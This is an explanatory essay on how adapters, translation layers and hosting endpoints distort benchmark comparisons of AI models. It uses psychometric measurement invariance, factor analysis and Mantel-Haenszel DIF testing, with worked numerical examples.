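# Measurement invariance when AI models are compared through adapters and translation layers

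## What stands between a test and the model being tested

Measurement invariance is a condition from psychometrics, the study of how tests measure people. It holds when test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, regardless of their group or the version of the test they take. A bad French translation of a mathematics exam may cause candidates to score lower than equally able candidates who take the original. The gap between the two groups' scores then reflects the translation as well as any difference in mathematical ability.

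Developers, researchers and governments rank language models by their scores on shared tests, but a test seldom reaches a model in its original form. Companies that offer models use different formats for requests and replies, so software has to translate the test's requests into a format the model accepts and translate the replies back. If that software treats two models differently, it may cause part of the gap between their scores.

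### Items, scores and ability

An item is one task or question in a test. Some items ask for a single answer, and others require many steps. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a "trial" and recommends several trials per task, because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader, which may be a few lines of code, a second model or a person, marks each trial. The score is usually the share of items that the model passed.

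Latent ability is what a test is meant to measure but cannot observe directly, such as skill at repairing software. A score is evidence of that ability, but it can misrepresent it. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

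### Adapter, harness and endpoint

An adapter is software that translates between a test's requests and one model's interface. Engineers also call it a shim, a translation layer or a compatibility layer. The harness is all the software around a model during a test, including the prompts, the tools, the memory handling and the adapter. Some writers distinguish an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from an agent harness, or scaffold, which lets the model act. An endpoint is a hosted service through which programs call a model. The model's developer or another company may run it. A model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, can have a dozen endpoints, each with its own serving software.

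In practice, the layers between a test and a model overlap. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) locates translation in four places: inside the calling program, in a proxy on the same machine, in a gateway that many users share, and behind the vendor's own endpoint. When translation happens behind the vendor's endpoint, the tester cannot inspect what the layer passes to the model.

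Compatibility layers exist because there are many providers and no common format. According to *LLM-Rosetta* (Ding, 2026), translating directly between every pair of N formats takes N(N−1)/2 translators, or 45 for ten formats, while routing everything through one central format takes ten. Much of the industry uses Chat Completions as the central format, which OpenAI built "in a single weekend", according to *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025). Other companies then offered endpoints that accept it, and libraries such as LiteLLM map more than a hundred providers onto it, so a tester can write the test once and change only the model's name.

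When one company's format is used as the common format, any information it has no place for is lost. Ding gives Google's grounding metadata as an example. Ding also argues that the major formats differ much more in syntax than in meaning. If so, most losses are avoidable, and Liu and colleagues did find translators dropping information that the target format could have carried.

### One task, from test runner to model and back

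In an invented test item, the model being tested plays a shop's support agent, and a second model plays a customer who wants a refund for a lamp. The agent has two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. The shop allows refunds within 30 days, and the lamp arrived 41 days ago, so the correct outcome is a refusal, with no refund in the shop's database.

The test runner begins with a list of messages, each with a role. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* lists the common roles, which are "system" for directions on how the model should act, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. Here the system message holds the shop's rules. Suppose that halfway through the conversation the runner adds a second system message saying that the refund tool is out of service. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's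 format call Claude. This layer moves every system message to the front and joins them, so the model receives the notice as though it had applied from the start. Liu and colleagues found that other translators delete such a message or relabel it as the user's. Relabelling keeps the words but lowers their authority, since developers train models to rank system instructions above a user's requests. A translator can also drop part of a message. When LiteLLM converts Anthropic's format to OpenAI's newer Responses format, it joins the text parts of the system prompt and ignores any other part, according to LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping*.

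The tool schemas are sent with the messages. Hugging Face's *Tool use* describes a tool as a function that the user supplies and the model may choose to call. Its schema gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Anthropic's layer ignores a field called "strict", which would guarantee that the model's arguments fit the schema, so a refund call might give the amount as a word where the shop's database needs a number. Sometimes the common format does not support the task at all. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Chat Completions does not support tool calls with GPT-6 Astra, so a tester who insisted on that format for every model could not run the lamp item on this one.

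The request also includes settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word), and reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before it answers. Providers support different settings, so an adapter has to handle the ones a provider lacks. By default, LiteLLM stops with an error, which alerts the tester to the problem. With one option switched on, it removes the setting and continues, as LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* explains. After this silent removal, the model uses its default value, but the results file may still list the value the tester requested.

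Such a loss can be large. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a comparison of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, across hosting companies on a mathematics competition. Several hosts scored 93.3 per cent, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0. A Microsoft employee confirmed that outdated serving software on Azure had ignored the effort setting and run every request at "medium" when the test had asked for "high". After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from Kimi's developer Moonshot AI, traces a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported for the company's models to wrong sampling settings. The company's own endpoint now enforces the right ones.

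At the endpoint, serving software converts the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, because a language model can only continue a sequence. The chat template defines this conversion. It inserts control tokens that mark where each speaker begins and ends, and these differ even between models trained from the same base. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong control tokens drastically reduces performance. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one such case. An engineer ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, and counted 218 successful tool calls in a test of about 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own endpoint. Two of the three faults were in the template step. vLLM did not pass the template an argument that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling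 a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as stray code. After both sides made fixes, the count rose to about a thousand.

To look up the order, the model writes a call in the notation it learned in training. The serving software has to find that call in the text and move it into a structured field, because most agent software reads only that field. *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is* (Wilson, 2026) reports that when the endpoint has no parser for the model's notation, the call arrives as ordinary text, no tool runs, and a voice agent may read the markup aloud to the caller. Wilson writes for LiveKit, which sells hosted models, but anyone can check the mechanism with a single request. A parser can also be too strict. The third fault in the Kimi K2 case was a parser that accepted call identifiers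 in only one exact form and discarded the whole call when the model wrote "search:2". Moonshot's own endpoint avoids this problem by renaming the identifiers in earlier messages before they reach the model. So a developer's endpoint may silently make repairs that other hosts of the same weights do not.

After the lookup runs, the harness sends the result back to the model for the next step. If the lookup failed, some translators omit the flag that marks the result as an error, and the model treats the failure as a normal answer. The model's earlier reasoning may also be lost. Reasoning models write private working before they reply, which Chat Completions drops between requests and the Responses interface keeps. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5 per cent better through Responses on TAUBench, a test of customer-service tasks much like the lamp item. The figure covers one model and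 comes from a vendor promoting its own product, though the direction is plausible. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, tells developers that they must send earlier reasoning back when a model thinks between tool calls, and an adapter without a field for reasoning cannot do this.

This loss affects some models more than others. By default, according to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 models reuse reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation and their predecessors do not. An adapter that discards this reasoning therefore removes context that only the newer models would have used.

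A model can process only so many tokens at once, including those it uses for private reasoning. When a conversation exceeds this limit, the harness has to cut the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (compaction). A separate cap limits each reply. If that cap is low, for example because an adapter lowered it, the model may use all of it on reasoning and return no visible text, so OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

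Requests also fail because of rate limits and timeouts. The harness retries a few times, then either excludes the item or marks it wrong, so a model can lose points because its endpoint is busy.

The grader comes last. Anthropic notes that graders written as code are brittle and may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. An adapter that changes the form of replies can cause this error. Adapter faults can also make a grader pass a model wrongly. In the lamp item, if the adapter loses every tool call, no refund appears in the database, and a grader that checks only the database passes the model even though it could not look up the order. Adapter faults mostly lower scores, but they can raise them when the correct outcome is that nothing happens.

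### Epoch AI's account of where scores diverge

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, has described this chain from the tester's side, separating the set-up of the benchmark from access to the model.

In the set-up, the scaffold affected scores far more than the prompt did. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions, and found that all four worded their prompts differently and that default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When it varied prompt and temperature for one open model, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, which is no more than chance variation on so short a test. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software projects, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent.

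According to developers' own figures cited by Epoch AI, using OpenAI's Responses interface instead of Chat Completions raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3 per cent, and using the native interface of the Chinese company MiniMax raises them on tau-bench (the same test as TAUBench) by 23 percentage points. Epoch AI judges bugs and instabilities at the companies that host models to be "the biggest source of evaluation errors". When it ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through many hosts, changing nothing else, every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated replies, and some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. On Amazon's service, gpt-oss scored the same at all three effort levels because the service never received the correct setting from OpenRouter, the intermediary that passed on the requests.

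Epoch AI averaged only four runs per host, and it counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, which it does not normally do for its published scores. This widens the gaps between hosts, because some of the answers counted as wrong are actually missing. Epoch AI also calls the scaffold the biggest influence in one half of its account and the host the biggest in the other, but it does not compare their effects on the same benchmark. The finding about new models seems to me more important for comparisons. Hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so comparing a new model with an old one through third-party endpoints probably puts the new one at a disadvantage.

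The software that runs a model can change its test scores even when no hosting company is involved. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues ran three small models on one graphics card with randomness switched off and changed only the software that ran them. Under one program, the scores of a small Llama model shifted by 5.5 points out of 100 on average, and those of a small Gemma model by 1 point.

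### A gap of ten points

Suppose a tester runs 200 items like the lamp refund on two models. The tester calls model X directly, through its developer's own interface, and reaches model Y through a compatibility layer. X passes 72 per cent and Y passes 62. Several things could explain the gap:

- X is better at the tasks.
- The layer altered Y's requests, for instance by moving a system message or dropping a tool field.
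- Y gave good replies that the layer or the endpoint failed to parse.
- Y ran with less reasoning effort, a lower token limit or no access to its earlier reasoning.
- Y's endpoint failed more often, and the harness counted the failures as wrong answers.
- The grader suits the form in which X's replies arrive.
- Chance. With 200 items and one trial each, a 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 1 point to 19, if one treats the two sets of results as independent.

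Several of these may be true at once, and they may not all bias the result in the same direction. If Y passed some tests only because tool calls were lost, X's real lead is larger than ten points.

Some of the explanations, such as timeouts, truncated replies and tool calls left in plain text, show up in the transcripts if the tester keeps them. A dropped setting or a relabelled system message is harder to catch, because the altered request is still valid, so the endpoint accepts it and the model answers. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual checks test whether a request is well formed and never compare it with the original. Adding more items would not help either. With 2,000 items the tester would know the size of the gap much more precisely, but X would still have run only without the layer and Y only with it.

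## Measurement invariance and its levels

Psychometrics has an exact condition for treating a gap in scores, such as the ten points between models X and Y, as a difference in ability. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, stated it as an equation, which he credited to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Let X now stand for a score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) for latent ability and g for the adapter. Scores are measurement invariant if

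F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F gives the probability of a score at or below each value, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side describes the scores expected from models of ability ξ when they run through adapter g, and the right side describes those expected from models of that ability whatever the adapter. If the two sides are equal, then once a model's ability is known, knowing which adapter it used adds no information about its score.

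Measurement invariance does not require average scores to be equal across adapters. If strong models mostly run through their developers' own interfaces and weak ones through a shared layer, the two averages will differ even if both adapters work perfectly. Equal averages do not establish invariance either, because an adapter that lowers scores may happen to be used with the stronger models.

Invariance also holds only for the grouping examined. Meredith warns that a test may be invariant between men and women but not when each sex is divided by age. Similarly, a layer that looks harmless overall may be faulty in one release or with only one host.

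Researchers cannot observe ξ, so they cannot check the equation directly. Instead, they assume a simple relation between ability and score and test whether it is the same in every group.

### Four levels

The usual relation is a straight line:

X = τ + λξ + ε

The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score when ability is zero. The loading λ (lambda) is the number of points the expected score rises for each additional unit of ability. The residual ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score, such as luck in the model's sampling, and it averages zero. Each item or subtest has its own intercept, loading and residual. Factor analysis estimates them from how item scores vary together across test-takers. A factor is the latent variable behind a set of items.

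Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, and each adds a requirement to the one above it in the table.

| Level | What is the same through every adapter | What a tester may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which ability | No numbers yet, only the kinds of ability involved |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | The size of gaps between models that share an adapter, and correlations with other measures |
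| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Average ability across adapters |
| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals ε | The chances that equally able models pass a cut-off |

An adapter breaks configural invariance when it changes the ability that an item draws on. For example, if an endpoint loses every tool call, every model passes the lamp item regardless of ability. A milder fault occurs when a layer describes the tools in a notation that some models have rarely seen, because scores then depend partly on a second ability, coping with the notation. Meredith suspected that test bias generally arises from latent variables like this one, which are unrelated to the test's purpose.

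Metric invariance fails when the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in score through one adapter than through another. Lost requests have this effect. If 30 per cent of requests fail at random and the harness marks them wrong, each model gets 70 per cent of the score it would have had. A loading of 10 and an intercept of 10 both fall to 7. A model that would have scored 90 loses 27 points, while one that would have scored 30 loses 9.

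A fault breaks scalar invariance but leaves metric invariance intact if it lowers every model's score by the same number of points, which few real faults do. Suppose a tenth of the items are so easy that every model solves them, and the layer garbles the answers to exactly those items. Every model then loses ten points, and the differences between their scores stay the same.

Strict invariance can fail even when average scores don't change. For example, an adapter that drops a temperature setting may make a model's scores vary more from run to run without changing their average. Suppose two models each have an expected score of 70 and the pass mark is 75. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points through one adapter and 8 points through the other, the models pass about 5 per cent and 27 per cent of the time, respectively. Meredith considered such differences in variability unfair to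 job applicants, because equally qualified people would have different chances of selection, and argued that fairness requires strict invariance. Wu, Li and Zumbo likewise hold that strict invariance is necessary for comparing constructs between countries.

*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) describes the accepted view that scalar invariance is enough in practice, since it gives test-takers of equal ability the same expected score. Sočan objects that practitioners know the score and want to infer the ability. Two people from different groups with the same total score may have different expected abilities, even under strict invariance.

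Sočan's result depends on ω (omega), the share of the variance in total scores that ability accounts for. Let C be a model's score converted into units of ability above the average. If the models on both adapters are equally able on average, the best estimate of a model's ability is ω × C. If ω is 0.9 through one adapter and 0.6 through the other, a score of C = 2 gives an estimate of 1.8 through the first and 1.2 through the second, because luck contributes more to a high score on a noisier test. The estimate includes another term if the two sets of models differ in average ability.

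Comparisons of AI models are nearly always between individuals, so Sočan's point matters more here than in surveys of nations. The discrepancy is small when ω is high through both adapters. A high ω is plausible for a benchmark with hundreds of items but doubtful for an agent test with twenty.

### A better model that ranks lower

Suppose adapters A and B both have λ = 10, but τ is 10 for A and 0 for B. A model with ability 6 scores 10 + 10 × 6 = 70 through A. A better model with ability 6.5 scores 10 × 6.5 = 65 through B and ranks lower.

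The two models would have scored 70 and 75 if both had run through A, and 60 and 65 if both had run through B. Using the same adapter for both gives the right order and the right gap, but using a different adapter for each reverses the order. Metric invariance holds here, but scalar invariance does not, because the adapters have different intercepts. The model on B must be more than one unit abler than the other to rank first. A tester who knew the difference in intercepts could correct the comparison by adding ten points to every score from B.

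Now let B's loading fall to 7.

| Ability | A (τ = 10, λ = 10) | B (τ = 0, λ = 10) | B (τ = 0, λ = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| 6 | 70 | 60 | 42 |
| 6.5 | 75 | 65 | 45.5 |
| 8 | 90 | 80 | 56 |

Through B, the gap between abilities 6 and 6.5 shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. A developer whose model improves from 6 to 8 would report a gain of 20 points through A but 14 through B. Adding a constant no longer repairs the comparison, because scores through B are 16 points lower than through A at ability 2 and 34 points lower at ability 8. A tester who measured the difference at ability 2 and added 16 points to every B score would still score the strongest model 18 points too low. Smaller gaps are also harder to distinguish from noise. If the residuals stay as large as before, detecting the same difference in ability through B takes about twice as many items, since (10/7)² is roughly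 2.

The order within B is still right, but only because the example assumes that B affects every model in the same way. A small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that harness software may affect models differently. The experiment ran three models on 15 retail tasks from TAUBench and changed only the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed one more task than Claude Haiku 4.5 with the standard tool-calling scaffold, and three more with a scaffold that adds worked examples to the prompt, a pattern that a change in λ would produce.

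Haiku and GPT-4o both scored 0.667 on the standard scaffold, but on the "react" scaffold Haiku scored 0.467 and GPT-4o 0.400. Differences in τ and λ between scaffolds cannot explain this gap, because under the linear model two models of equal ability have equal expected scores whatever the values of τ and λ. A gap in expected scores would mean that the scaffold suits one model better. But each score comes from one trial of 15 tasks, and the gap is a single task, so chance could easily account for it.

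### Items that a model passes or fails

A straight line suits a total score better than a single item, which a model simply passes or fails. Meredith handles such items by supposing a hidden continuous performance that follows the linear model. The test-taker passes when this performance exceeds a threshold c. If ε has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of passing is

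P(pass) = Φ((τ + λξ − c) / σ) = Φ(a(ξ − b)), with a = λ/σ and b = (c − τ)/λ

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models single items, calls b the difficulty and a the discrimination. A test-taker whose ability equals b has an even chance of passing, and a large a means that the item separates those just above b sharply from those just below.

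The formulas connect the terms of factor analysis to those of item response theory. An adapter that lowers τ makes the item harder. One that lowers λ makes it less discriminating and usually changes its difficulty as well. Extra noise raises σ, which reduces discrimination, so noise alone can change pass rates. For this reason, Meredith asserted that the same curve holds in every group only if the hidden performance is strictly invariant. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) compared the two approaches by using both to check whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable.

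The same increase in difficulty can lower models' percentage scores by different amounts. Most software replaces Φ with the very similar logistic curve, P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(ξ − b))). If an item has a = 1 and the adapter raises its difficulty from 6 to 7, a model of ability 6 drops from 50 per cent to 27, a model of ability 8 from 88 to 73, and a model of ability 11 from 99 to 98. The drop is 23 points in the middle of the range and about 1 at the top, so the adapter may be affecting two models identically even when the stronger one loses less.

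Random request failures do not fit these curves. If 30 per cent of requests fail, even a perfect model passes only 70 per cent of the time, and no values of a and b produce such a ceiling. Meredith lists this as a separate way for invariance to fail, in which the shape of the relation changes as well as its constants. An adapter may also make some items harder but not others, which is called differential item functioning.

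### Testing the levels

Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis is the standard test of measurement invariance. "Confirmatory" means the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor. Under the linear model, the covariance of two items on one factor is the product of their loadings times the variance of ability, and an item's mean is its intercept τ plus its loading λ times the average ability. Software searches for the parameter values that predict covariances and means closest to the observed ones.

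Researchers test invariance by fitting a series of increasingly restricted models. In the configural model, all groups share the same pattern of items and factors but have their own loadings, intercepts and residual variances. The metric model makes the loadings equal across groups, the scalar model also makes the intercepts equal, and the strict model adds the residual variances. Each restriction can only worsen the fit, and the researcher rejects a level if the fit worsens too much. Meredith stresses that the analysis must include the means. Subtracting ten points from every score leaves all the covariances unchanged, so covariances alone cannot reveal a violation of scalar invariance alone.

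Several indices measure fit. The chi-square statistic tests whether the model reproduces the data exactly, and in large samples it rejects almost any model. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far the model improves on one in which no items are related, with 1 as the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, with 0 as the best. A common standard for a single model is a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, allowed the CFI to fall by 0.010 and the RMSEA to rise by 0.015 from one level of invariance to the next. It adds that researchers have not agreed on the cut-offs.

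A comparison of male and female students shows how much depends on that choice. *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students' perception, motivation, and performance* reports a configural model with a CFI of 0.977 and an RMSEA of 0.049. Equal loadings barely changed the fit. Equal intercepts raised chi-square by 70.15 for 15 added restrictions, a highly significant loss of fit, but the CFI fell by exactly 0.010, and the study accepted scalar invariance. It rejected equal residual variances. Even the configural model did not fit by the chi-square test. Hayduk (2016) criticises this habit in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, arguing that factor analysts have long neglected to test the configural model properly and have left a large backlog of deficient invariance studies.

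Comparisons of AI models seldom get as far as these disputes because they have too few test-takers. Meredith's example used twelve tests taken by 157 people, and *Development and validation of the perceived university employment support scale* used 560 students to establish all four levels for one questionnaire. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) states that factor analysis of any kind requires more than 100 cases. A tester who compares two adapters may have only ten models. With ten models and twelve items, the covariance matrix is singular, meaning that some combinations of items show no variation, and the usual estimation method cannot run.

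Running each model hundreds of times does not solve the problem, because a model's ability stays the same from one run to the next. Ability therefore has zero variance across runs and produces no covariance between items. Any remaining correlations between items come from something else, such as the temperature setting.

Public leaderboards offer thousands of models, but fewer independent ones. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and point out that many are variants of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Testing an adapter would also require a large set of models on each side of the comparison. A tester with only a handful of models can still run them through both adapters and compare the results item by item.

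### Human personality tests given to language models

Researchers have taken the formal procedure furthest in studies that compare humans and language models on personality questionnaires, but the attempts stopped at the configural step.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire on five traits, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Because factor analysis needs variation and the models otherwise gave nearly the same answers each time, the researchers asked each model to play 100 fictional people. They fitted several versions of the five-trait theory to the answers. In the version with three facets per trait, human data reached a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.90, while the best result for any language model was 0.61. When they added a factor for the general tendency to agree, human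 data reached or nearly reached the usual standard, but the software found no solution for any of the language models. Since the theory did not fit any language model's answers when each was analyzed separately, the researchers could not go on to the multi-group test.

Simple statistics would not have revealed the failure. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely a test's items correlate with one another, was 0.94 for Llama 2 in one condition, a value most researchers would welcome. On a separate questionnaire, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, far more than people did in a sample of about a million.

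In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, without personas and at varying temperatures, and answers from 365 people. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. On a questionnaire about dark traits such as sadism, the other two models' answers lacked the correlations that a common factor would produce. On the HEXACO-60, which covers six traits, GPT-3.5's data gave correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible, and GPT-4's gave no solution. Peereboom and colleagues therefore could not run the invariance test either.

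The mismatch is visible in a single BFI-2 item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) examined in a later position paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 over 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in human answers and 6 per cent in GPT-4's. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the BFI-2's 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

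*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that human groups often fail these tests too, so failure is weak evidence of a problem specific to language models. The objection has some force, since Peereboom and colleagues' own human sample reached a CFI of only 0.75. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a similar dispute among survey researchers. Some consider strict invariance too restrictive for comparing countries, while others show that ignoring violations distorts conclusions. Low fit indices are therefore weak evidence of such a problem. Answers that never vary and statistical models that yield no solution are stronger evidence, because the human samples had neither problem.

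It is also unclear what these studies sampled. Both treat one model as a population, so the variation in their data comes from personas or temperature. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) had avoided conventional factor analysis on the grounds that differences between prompts are not random differences between individuals.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by giving 25 different models a questionnaire written for language models. Its five factors reappeared when the researchers split the data in half, with a similarity of at least 0.957 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that random factors can exceed 0.85 on this measure in data from language models, though 0.957 is well above that. Confirmatory fit was still poor, with a CFI between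 0.53 and 0.65. More troubling for comparisons, the models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same traits, with an average correlation of −0.07.

### Whether the trait exists at all

Peereboom and colleagues make the more basic objection that a language model may have no personality to measure. Sühr and colleagues compare testing a model's personality to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Both groups start from a definition of validity by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and co-authors, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If the attribute ξ does not exist, the equation F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ) is neither true nor false of the scores, because there is no ξ to condition on.

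The objection is weaker for capability tests. A model that fixes more software bugs than another has more of some capability, whatever its nature. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the figure at almost 70 per cent and found up to three factors worth keeping. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but from only 19 models, and cites 66 per cent from an earlier study of 591 models.

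Confirmatory models also fit capability data better than they fit the personality data. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures and obtained RMSEA values between 0.04 and 0.09, whereas the BFI-2 studies found 0.10 or more for every language model. However, the structure with the best RMSEA was among the worst at predicting held-out answers. In every structure, some items stayed correlated after the analysis controlled for ability. Near-duplicate questions could cause this, and so could an adapter fault that affects every item that needs a certain tool.

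Finding a strong common factor does not show what that factor is. Sühr and colleagues suggest that it may reflect little more than model size and the amount of training data. They also question whether benchmarks are invariant between models. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law raises a model's average without making it more intelligent in general. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) adds that an analysis that assumes one ability per model cannot detect whether that ability is a mixture of several.

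These doubts matter less when the groups are adapters. Comparing humans with language models requires assuming that two very different kinds of test-taker share a trait. A comparison of two adapters can use the same model with the same weights, so the model has the same amount of whatever the test measures under both adapters. The failures with personality questionnaires are therefore no reason to expect capability scores to be incomparable across adapters. But they do show that a test can produce consistent-looking scores when its assumed structure is wrong, and this can happen with capability tests too.

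Psychometricians treat a difference in ability (ξ) between groups as a finding and a difference in τ or λ as a defect of the test. Before any analysis can tell the two apart, a tester has to decide what "ability" means, which data cannot settle. For example, an adapter that discards a model's earlier reasoning lowers its score on long tasks. If "ability" means what the weights can do under good conditions, the adapter has biased the measurement. If it means what the model and its software can do together, the adapter has reduced the ability itself, and the lower score is accurate.

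## Differential item functioning: tasks that an adapter makes harder

An adapter rarely affects every task equally. A layer that garbles tool calls may cause failures on the lamp item without affecting a question about algebra, and total scores don't show which items were affected. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. Here, the groups are the adapters. DIF is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item, and a tester can look for it without a full factor analysis.

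### DIF and differences in ability

An item with no DIF can still have different pass rates through two adapters if stronger models make more of the attempts through one of them. Suppose weaker models pass an item 50 per cent of the time and stronger models 80 per cent, whichever adapter they use. Stronger models make 300 of 400 direct attempts but only 100 of 400 attempts through a shared layer. The pass rates are then 72.5 per cent and 57.5 per cent. This 15-point gap comes from a real difference in ability between the groups, which psychometricians call "impact".

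In their review *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) warn that DIF does not prove an item unfair. A tester might match models on short factual questions and then check a tool-calling item for DIF. If the models on one adapter were better with tools than their factual scores suggest, the item would appear to have DIF because the matching left out part of the ability that the test is meant to measure.

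An adapter can change an item in two ways, which show up in the logistic curve for a single item:

log-odds of passing = (a + γ)ξ + d + δ

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. As before, ξ is ability and a is discrimination. The intercept d equals −ab, where b is the item's difficulty, so an easier item has a higher d. One adapter is the reference, and its γ (gamma) and δ (delta) are both zero. For any other adapter, γ and δ are the changes it makes to the item.

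DIF is uniform when δ is nonzero and γ is zero. The adapter then multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor at every level of ability, as a layer that shortened the refund tool's description might do. DIF is non-uniform when γ is nonzero, which means the effect depends on ability. A parser that loses some tool calls would cause non-uniform DIF on the lamp item. Weak models that try to issue a wrongful refund would sometimes pass because the parser lost the call, while strong models that would have refused anyway would gain nothing.

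### The Mantel-Haenszel test

*Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) took a method that Mantel and Haenszel had devised for medical data and applied it to test items. According to *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992), the method became the standard way of detecting DIF at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation.

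The tester first sorts test-takers into strata of similar ability, based on either their total score or their score on all items except the one under study. Within each stratum, the tester counts each group's passes and failures on the studied item. In this invented example, the item requires a tool call, there are two strata, and each adapter has 100 attempts in each stratum.

| Stratum | Connection | Pass | Fail |
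|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | Direct | 50 | 50 |
| Lower ability | Adapter | 30 | 70 |
| Higher ability | Direct | 80 | 20 |
| Higher ability | Adapter | 60 | 40 |

The next step is to calculate an odds ratio for each stratum. In the lower stratum, the odds of passing are 50/50 = 1 directly and 30/70 = 0.43 through the adapter, so the odds ratio is 2.33. In the higher stratum, the odds are 4 directly and 1.5 through the adapter, so the ratio is 2.67.

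The Mantel-Haenszel formula combines these into a common odds ratio, α (alpha), giving more weight to strata with more data:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of passes and failures in direct attempts, C and D are the same counts for attempts through the adapter, N is the number of attempts in the stratum, and Σ is the sum over strata. The result is (17.5 + 16) / (7.5 + 6) = 2.48. At equal ability, the odds of passing are about 2.5 times as high without the adapter.

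To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester works out how many direct attempts would have passed if the adapter made no difference. Half of all attempts were direct, so they should account for half the passes, 40 in the lower stratum and 70 in the higher. That makes 110, and the actual number is 130. The test statistic is

χ² = (|130 − 110| − 0.5)² / 22.6 = 16.8

where 22.6 is the variance of the number of direct passes when the adapter has no effect. Chance alone would produce a value this large about 4 times in 100,000.

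ETS converts the odds ratio to its delta scale of difficulty by multiplying the natural logarithm of α by −2.35. The result here is −2.1, and the minus sign means the item is harder through the adapter. ETS treats an effect as large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. This effect meets both conditions, with a 95 per cent interval from −3.1 to −1.1.

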